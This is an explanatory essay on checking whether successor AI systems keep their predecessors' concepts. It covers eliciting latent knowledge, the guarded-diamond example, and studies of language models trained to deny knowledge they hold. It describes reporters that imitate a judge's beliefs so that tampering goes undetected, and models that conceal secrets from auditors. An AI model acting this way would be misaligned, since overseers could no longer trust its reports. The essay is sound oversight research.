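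For each value, Xu and colleagues computed a steering vector from the two kinds of option, using only the Chinese dilemmas. Adding this vector raised the models' agreement with the values in all five other languages. They infer that the models' representations of values are partly shared across languages. Before steering, however, the models' agreement with the values differed between languages, even though the dilemmas were the same. Mistral-7B's average agreement score was 63.6 in Chinese and 88.1 in English.

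The transfer shows that a direction learned in one language has an effect in another, but not that "freedom" covers the same cases in both, because every English dilemma is a translation of one written to fit the Chinese concept. A vector could also raise agreement with several values at once if it represented something as general as putting the public good above private gain. Each test used a single network that had learned all six languages together, and there is less reason to expect two separately trained models to share a direction.

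Before involving any model, Xu and colleagues matched the twelve Chinese values to Schwartz's to find plausible conflicts for each one. Some had a clear counterpart, and others corresponded to a whole region of his scheme. Prosperity, which they define as a nation's economic and military strength, had no direct counterpart. A model with strong views on prosperity could therefore receive the same Schwartz profile as a model without such views.

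### Utilities from choices between outcomes

A different approach drops the value words and asks models to choose. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave models pairs of outcomes described in text and asked which they preferred, repeating each question to see how often each option won. They assumed that an outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with a spread σ. The model then chooses A over B with probability

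Φ((μ_A − μ_B)/√(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ converts a difference into a probability, giving 0.5 for a difference of 0 and about 0.84 for a difference of 1. Fitting the averages and spreads to thousands of choices produces a utility for every outcome.

All the models rated the same descriptions, so Mazeika and colleagues could compare the lists of utilities directly. They reported that the lists became more similar as models became more capable, and suggested that overlapping training data might be the reason. They also calculated exchange rates, such as how many lives of people of one religion GPT-4o would value the same as a given number of lives of people of another. They found the utilities largely stable when they repeated the questions in other languages, with different syntax, framing and option labels, and in the middle of software tasks.

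A later paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), tested whether models would produce better work in return for outcomes they appeared to prefer in choices of this kind. None reliably did, although a prompt urging more effort did improve their work. The fitted utilities therefore describe answers to questions and may not describe anything the models pursue. Two models with similar utilities may share a way of answering rather than a goal.

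The format of the questions can also create preferences. A forced choice produces a ranking even from a model that is indifferent. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a warning by Khan and colleagues (2025) that narrow experiments can give an incomplete picture of models' cultural values. In a related test in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), models estimated how a described person would value flights, apartments and hotel rooms. If the person would pay $40 more for flight A than for B, and $30 more for B than for C, she should pay $70 more for A than for C. The models' estimates did not fit any single set of dollar values. These were guesses about someone else, so they don't refute the results on models' own choices, but they show that a model's answers can each be plausible even when no utility function fits them all.

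Describing outcomes in words brings back the problem that choices were supposed to avoid. Both heating controllers might give a high utility to "the living room is occupied and warm", but the successor might count a room as occupied when only a sleeping dog is in it. Their utilities would then match even though they prefer different states of the house. A more specific description, such as "a dog is asleep in a warm room and nobody is at home", would expose the difference, but only if someone thought of that case.

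### Concepts as regions

Since the difficulty is in the boundaries of concepts, a measure could represent those boundaries directly. The philosophers Martin Peterson and Peter Gärdenfors proposed this in *How to Measure Value Alignment in AI* (2023). They built on Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which each dimension is a quality that things can have more or less of, and a concept is a region of the space. The regions of natural concepts are convex, so anything between two members is also a member. Often each concept has a prototype, its most typical case, and a new case belongs to the concept with the nearest prototype. Values and norms can also be regions in such a space, and a system is better aligned the more its regions resemble the human ones.

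Suppose answers are scored from 0 to 1 on two dimensions, how true their statements are and how accurate an impression they leave. A predecessor model and its successor share the same prototypes, a full and correct answer at (1, 1) and a plain lie at (0, 0), and differ only in how they measure distance. The predecessor gives squared differences in the impression four times the weight of those in the statements, and the successor does the reverse.

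| Answer | Truth of the statements | Accuracy of the impression | Predecessor | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full and correct answer | 1 | 1 | Honest | Honest |
| Plain lie | 0 | 0 | Dishonest | Dishonest |
| Misleading truth | 0.9 | 0.2 | Dishonest | Honest |
| Useful simplification | 0.2 | 0.9 | Honest | Dishonest |

The two systems disagree over three-eighths of the square, but a test that uses only typical cases would not reveal this. How much the disagreement matters again depends on the weights. If nearly all real answers lie close to one of the prototypes, it will seldom matter until the successor starts to look for answers that are true but misleading.

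Developers could find such a boundary by writing a series of gradually changing answers and noting where each system's verdict flips. The result depends on the series. If the answers stay true but leave a less and less accurate impression, the predecessor's verdict flips when accuracy falls below 0.375, and the successor's never does. But if the series runs from the full answer to the plain lie, so that truth and accuracy fall together, both verdicts flip at the halfway point and the two concepts look identical.

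The main difficulty is choosing the dimensions. Researchers can estimate them with multidimensional scaling, in which they ask which cases are similar and place the cases so that the distances fit those judgments. But two models may need different dimensions. For example, the successor's verdict might also depend on whether the listener is likely to act on the answer, a factor the predecessor ignored. If nobody thought to vary that factor, every test series would hold it fixed, and both systems could give the same verdict on every answer tested.

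## Can a judge with fewer concepts check a system that has more?

Testers can't deliberately vary a factor they have no concept of, and a successor usually has concepts that its judge lacks, whether the judge is a person or the predecessor. Developers build successors to predict and act better, and better prediction tends to come from distinctions that the old system did not draw. A successor built mainly to be cheaper may be an exception.

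Judges can misread behaviour even when they have the concepts to describe it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recounts an early example in which researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, using ratings from people who watched videos of it. Some raters thought the hand was holding the ball when it was only in front of it, so the training rewarded the wrong behaviour. A second camera angle would have corrected these raters because they knew what grasping was, but extra angles would not help a judge who lacks the concept.

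### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, is the best-known statement of the problem. In its example, an AI system operates the locks and machinery of a vault that protects a diamond, because most of the useful sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions to predict the footage that would follow. People rate samples of predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the actions with the best predicted rating.

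Some sequences of actions would make the footage look reassuring even though the diamond is gone, for example by tampering with the camera or replacing the diamond with a fake. The predictor can forecast that footage accurately only if its calculations account for the tampering or the fake. It therefore contains the information people need, and eliciting latent knowledge means training it to report that information.

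The obvious method is to train a reporter, an extra output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can supply reliable training answers only where they are sure what happened, for instance when a weak AI system runs the vault and any tampering is easy to spot. The developers hope the reporter will also answer correctly where people can't tell.

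At least two very different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator is an ontology map that converts the variables in the predictor's world model into a person's categories. For example, if the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point with the diamond and reports "in the vault", "in the robber's pack" or "out of the country". The human simulator uses only the footage and the actions to work out what a person would conclude from them.

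| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber swaps it for a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data can include the first two cases but not the third, because people would label it wrongly. The two reporters agree on everything in the data, so their training errors are equal. If people sometimes make labeling mistakes, the human simulator has the lower error, because it reproduces the mistakes.

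The same thing can happen when the judge is a predecessor. Suppose the old heating controller relied on motion sensors and recorded a room as empty whenever the person in it sat still. A reporter that predicts the old controller's records would match them perfectly, so it would look like the ideal way to carry over the old goal, but using it would leave people who sit still in unheated rooms.

### Better labels and simpler reporters

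Christiano and colleagues test training methods on paper. One researcher proposes a method, and another tries to describe a plausible world in which it produces a bad reporter. One such world is enough to reject the method. They usually assume that the predictor and the person both reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. Real neural networks are messier, but Christiano and colleagues see no reason why that would make an honest reporter easier to train.

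One remedy is to get labels from someone who knows more than the viewer of the footage. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer thinks to check only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates the observer now gives wrong answers in training, while the direct translator gives right ones.

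The counterexample is a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, one who checks all hundred weaknesses. It answers correctly whenever a human operator does the tampering, but fails when the AI system exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows. Developers could use AI assistants to teach people more, but some knowledge may be much easier to acquire by training a predictor than by teaching people. Developers could also ask people to adopt whatever world model predicts best. In the worst case, that model has no variable for "diamond", and people who adopted it would not know how to label anything except the footage. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology identification" for the task of finding the correspondence between a person's model of the world and the AI system's.

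Another remedy is to keep the same labels and penalise complicated reporters during training. The direct translator may well be simpler than the human simulator, because it needs only a rule for each concept, while the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world. If so, the penalty would favour the direct translator.

Penalising complexity works only while the predictor is small. The size of the human simulator depends on the human model, which stays the same, while the direct translator becomes more complicated as the predictor's model moves further from human concepts. Counting the people in a room is easy if the predictor represents solid bodies, harder if it represents molecules, and even harder if it represents fields. At some point the translator becomes more complicated than the simulator, and the penalty favours the simulator. In a line of successors,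 a penalty that works for one generation could therefore select the wrong reporter in the next without any visible change in the training error.

Another idea, from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state, since the human simulator gives the same answer whenever the footage looks the same. But a bad reporter could use that state as a random seed to choose a story that fits the footage, then answer as if the story were true. Its answers would vary more without being more accurate.

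None of this shows that a bad reporter is likely. Ordinary training on easy questions might produce the direct translator, and some optimists expect it to, according to Christiano and colleagues. The group plans for the worst case because a method that works on systems of roughly human ability may fail soon after systems pass that level, leaving little time to replace it. In 2021, Christiano put the chance that a solution that works in the worst case exists at about 50%.

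### Experiments on trained models

Later work mostly replaced imagined predictors with language models whose hidden information the researchers already know. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) assumes that the model has the relevant knowledge but that its output is untrustworthy, and uses probes to look for activation patterns that indicate the truth. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), linear probes recovered correct answers from such models even when their outputs were wrong.

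Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One family wrote replies that assumed the user was a woman but denied knowing the user's gender. An auditor, itself a language model, then tried to guess the secret using various techniques, some of which required access to the trained model's internal states. The most effective techniques did not need this access. They involved writing the opening words of the trained model's reply and letting it continue.

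That result is encouraging for finding out what a model conceals. It is weaker evidence about auditing a successor with new concepts, because the auditor already had a word for every secret. The denying models withheld information they had, whereas the predictor in the vault may have no variable that corresponds to "diamond".

Methods from 2026 change the training instead of inspecting the finished model. *Split Personality Training* trains a second persona within the model, with direct access to the model's internal states, to reveal what the main persona leaves out. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* starts from the two reporters and trains a model under judges of varying quality, telling it how good each judge is. After training, developers ask for the behaviour that an ideal judge would approve. This could work if the model extrapolates towards the truth. The model could also extrapolate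 to a slightly better version of the best judge in training, who would still miss the transistor attack, and developers could not tell which had happened from the training data alone.

### A judge whose mistakes are known

Lang and Forré start from the judge's mistakes. If a rater praises the robot hand because she wrongly believes it is holding the ball, her rating is still good evidence that she values grasping. Someone who knew what she believed could attribute the rating to the behaviour she thought she saw.

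Their model describes a course of events, ξ, by a list of numbers, λ(ξ), that records how strongly each of the judge's features is present. They call λ the judge's ontology. Another list, R, records how much she values each feature. The score she intends is the sum of the strengths, each multiplied by its value:

G(ξ) = ⟨λ(ξ), R⟩.

The judge may not see or understand everything that happened. From an observation o she forms beliefs about the features, ε(o), and gives the rating

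G_O(o) = ⟨ε(o), R⟩.

Both formulas are linear in R, so one matrix can represent the ontology and another can represent the beliefs. The question is whether developers who know λ, ε and the ratings can work out G.

A smaller version of one of Lang and Forré's examples shows when a judge with fewer concepts can check a system that has more. A reviewer rates computer code and cares about three features: whether it has a security hole, whether it is simple and whether it works. She overlooks the security hole in program C.

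| Program | True features (hole, simple, works) | Features she believes in | Her rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| B | (0, 1, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 4 |
| C | (1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) | 3 |
| D | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | −1 |

Her rating of A shows that she values working code at 3, and her rating of B shows that she adds 1 for simplicity. If she had rated only A, B and C, her ratings would fit any value for a hole, because she never believed she was looking at one. They would fit even +10, and a system trained on that value would plant holes. But she rated D −1, which is the sum of 3, 1 and the value of a hole, so the value of a hole must be −5. The intended score of C is therefore 3 − 5 = −2, although she rated it 3.

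The general condition is that every true list of features must be a weighted sum of lists that the judge believed in. Here, C's true features are D's believed features minus B's plus A's:

(1, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 1) − (0, 1, 1) + (0, 0, 1).

The same sum applied to the ratings, −1 − 4 + 3, gives −2 again. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings leave no ambiguity about G, and prove this condition is sufficient. It is not always necessary, because prior knowledge about the judge's values can make up for missing observations. In practice, completeness allows the judge to miss problems often, as long as she sometimes notices each kind of problem and the developers know when she missed one.

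### Translating the judge's features

Nobody has a list of a real judge's features, so Lang and Forré ask when another model can stand in for hers. Let λ̂ and ε̂ be the ontology and beliefs in the stand-in's own features. A linear ontology translation is a matrix Ψ that turns the stand-in's features into the judge's for every course of events:

Ψλ̂(ξ) = λ(ξ).

The map Ψ is belief-compatible if it also turns the stand-in's beliefs into the judge's, so that Ψε̂(o) = ε(o) for every observation o. The stand-in then has to miss whatever the judge misses.

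Values are translated in the opposite direction from beliefs, by a linear map Φ called a morphism. Φ turns any values the judge might have into values for the stand-in's features without changing any intended score or rating. If a belief-compatible translation Ψ exists, its transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged) is a morphism.

Suppose the successor distinguishes holes that leak data from holes that let an intruder in, while the reviewer has only "hole". Leaving simplicity aside, her features are (hole, works) and the successor's are (leak, intruder, works). The translation into her features adds the successor's first two numbers, so (1, 0, 1) becomes (1, 1). Her values of (−5, 3) become (−5, −5, 3) in the successor's features, and working code with a leak scores −2 in either set of features. This is de Blanc's translated goal in linear form.

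Learning the judge's values in the finer vocabulary requires more feedback, though. Suppose the reviewer has rated working code without a hole and working code with a leak, and has never noticed an intruder hole. These ratings determine her values in her own two features. In the successor's features, her beliefs are (0, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 1), and no weighted sum of these gives (0, 1, 1), so the value of an intruder hole is undetermined. Lang and Forré prove that a stand-in able to represent everything the judge's model can represent always leaves at least as much ambiguity as her own model. Developers could require both kinds of hole to have the same value, but this amounts to supplying the ontology map by hand.

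Lang and Forré suggest using the activations of a very capable model as λ̂. For ε̂ they need activations that reflect the judge's blind spots, and they propose three ways to get them: give the model only what the judge saw, instruct it to think like a typical evaluator, or use an earlier checkpoint (a copy saved earlier in training). Developers would fit a weighted sum of the ε̂ activations to the ratings, then apply the same weights to the λ̂ activations. They call the proposal preliminary and did not test it. They note that an instruction may change what a model writes without changing its internal representations.

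The checkpoint idea comes closest to a handover, because the earlier checkpoint is a kind of predecessor. But one set of weights works for both copies only if each activation means the same thing in both, and further training can change that. An early checkpoint may also miss different things than a person would. Part of the problem becomes easier if the predecessor is the judge, because developers can run it on any observation and record how it classifies the case, whereas they have to guess what a person believes.

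### Would automatic translation prove too much?

In every case so far, there has been a correct answer about whether the judge's concept applies, even if she couldn't give it. The essay *implications of automated ontology identification* questions whether an algorithm could safely find those answers from a limited set of clear cases. Its argument has three premises.

- There is a true boundary, so each case has a correct answer of yes or no.
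- The algorithm is conservative. It answers yes only when the correct answer is yes.
- The algorithm generalises. Whatever set of labelled cases it starts from, it correctly labels at least one case outside the set.

If all three hold, developers can add the newly labelled case to the set and run the algorithm again. The set keeps growing without errors, and the process seems to end only with a perfect classifier. But the original labels were plain answers to factual questions. The essay calls it implausible that they contained enough information to extend a concept to cases where the right extension depends on what people value.

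One commenter thought the clear cases might reveal enough about human values to show an algorithm when to stop. The essay's author replied with the example of a robot surgeon that considers a plan to turn a pet dog into its mirror image. Every organ would work, but the molecules in the dog's body would be reversed, so it couldn't digest any food on Earth and would starve. If the owner has only asked for a healthy dog and has never heard of mirror-image molecules, nothing in her examples distinguishes this change from turning the dog around. The same transformation would be harmless to a diamond in a vault. The author thought a system would have to know what people value in a dog to tell these cases apart.

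The example is disputable, because most people would call a dog that starves within days unhealthy. A system that knew both chemistry and how people use the word "healthy" might classify the dog correctly. But it would be relying on much more than the owner's labelled cases, which supports the author's narrower claim that those cases are not enough.

Critics also objected to the repetition, because a set can keep growing without getting closer to complete. Suppose a classifier handles articles of up to 100,000 characters, and each round adds articles with one more blank space at the end. The classifier handles more cases after every round but never learns anything about a new kind of article. The essay's author accepted that the argument may need a much stronger premise, for example that each round solves a fixed share of the remaining cases.

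Realistic guarantees are also less than certain. If a verdict depends on ten labels, each with a 99% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 90% of the time. The author suggested requiring agreement between several reporters that use different sensors, such as cameras and microphones. A critic replied that these sensors are subject to the same physical laws, so their errors may coincide. Both sides agreed that repetition cannot extract more than the original labels contain, though the author added that it is unclear how much that is. Another commenter suggested an algorithm that grows less confident as it moves away from the clear cases, and saw no paradox in that version.

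The dispute over the true boundary of a concept matters most when the concept is part of a goal. One critic argued that the boundary need not cover every case. If someone takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and reassembles it, a reporter could answer "ambiguous", and a planner could choose futures in which the diamond is clearly safe. The author had replied to similar doubts that without a fact of the matter, a safety guarantee has no content. That is a good answer to someone who denies all boundaries, but it doesn't rule out a boundary that covers only the clear cases. Christiano and colleagues similarly limit their problem to straightforward questions on which an answer would be unambiguously wrong.

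The mirrored dog is still a problem for the partial boundary, because the reporter has to recognise the case as unclear when the owner would have called it an obvious yes. The author admits to having no formal proof of impossibility, so a reporter that answers narrow questions about diamonds may still be possible. The argument gives more reason to doubt that developers can extend "healthy" or "occupied" through a series of successors by having each one label the next one's training cases.

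### Checking a successor step by step

These results suggest how developers could check whether a successor system has a concept that can express the old goal. For example, developers replacing the motion-sensing heating controller with one that uses thermal cameras might want to find the concept "occupied" in the new controller.

**The cases should be ones that both systems can observe.** A winter's record from both controllers in the same house might cover 5,000 moments. For some of those moments, a person also looks into the room, so that not every label comes from the old controller. Researchers routinely give two trained models the same inputs, as in the comparisons of vision and language models on photographs and captions. Independent labels are harder to get, though Cywiński and colleagues had them because they planted the secrets themselves.

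To fit a map, the developers use 4,000 of the moments to look for a weighted sum of the successor's activations that separates occupied rooms from empty ones. Researchers have also fitted maps between trained language models of different sizes and families, though concepts such as food or animals transferred unevenly.

We can test the map on the other 1,000 moments, but agreement with the old controller is a poor measure if the old controller was sometimes wrong. If it was wrong in 20 of those moments because someone was sitting still, a map that finds the people would agree with it 980 times, while a map that predicts its records would agree all 1,000 times. Ranking the maps by agreement would therefore select the wrong one. Somebody must have looked into the room during the 20 moments to show that the first map was right every time and the second was always wrong.

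| Map | Agreement with the old controller | Correct when the old controller was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finds people | 980 of 1,000 | 20 of 20 |
| Predicts the old controller's records | 1,000 of 1,000 | 0 of 20 |

Researchers have tested maps between models on words and categories left out of the fitting, and the work on quirky models comes close to the check in the last column. People knew the right answers in all of these experiments, so the results do not cover the case that worried Christiano and colleagues, where the successor has knowledge that nobody can check by looking into the room.

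**The developers look for cases that the old vocabulary lumps together.** They take all the moments that the map classifies as "occupied" and see how the successor's activations vary among them. They might find separate groups for people asleep, people with a fever and toddlers on the floor. For each group they check whether the successor heats the room differently, and if it does, they ask people whether the difference is acceptable. Crosscoders can already list features that only one of two models uses, and steering shows which of them affect behaviour. None of the studies described here searched within a category from a predecessor's goal, and none ran all four steps together.

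Lang and Forré's completeness condition could guide this search, although nobody seems to have applied it to a trained model. If the successor's activations in occupied rooms vary along 60 independent directions, and the cases the judge has rated vary along only 40 of them, her ratings do not determine the value of the other 20. Real activations are noisy, so a large sample will vary slightly in every direction. The developers would therefore need to measure how strongly the ratings constrain each direction. The theory covers only the exact case and does not yet provide such a measure.

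How developers present a new group to people also matters. The mirrored dog might well form its own group in a capable system's activations, but an owner who saw only a photograph would approve it. She would need to know what happens when the dog next eats, so developers should show the predicted consequences of each group along with examples of it. Those predictions come from the successor, and to trust them, developers need a reporter that translates the successor's activations into terms people understand.
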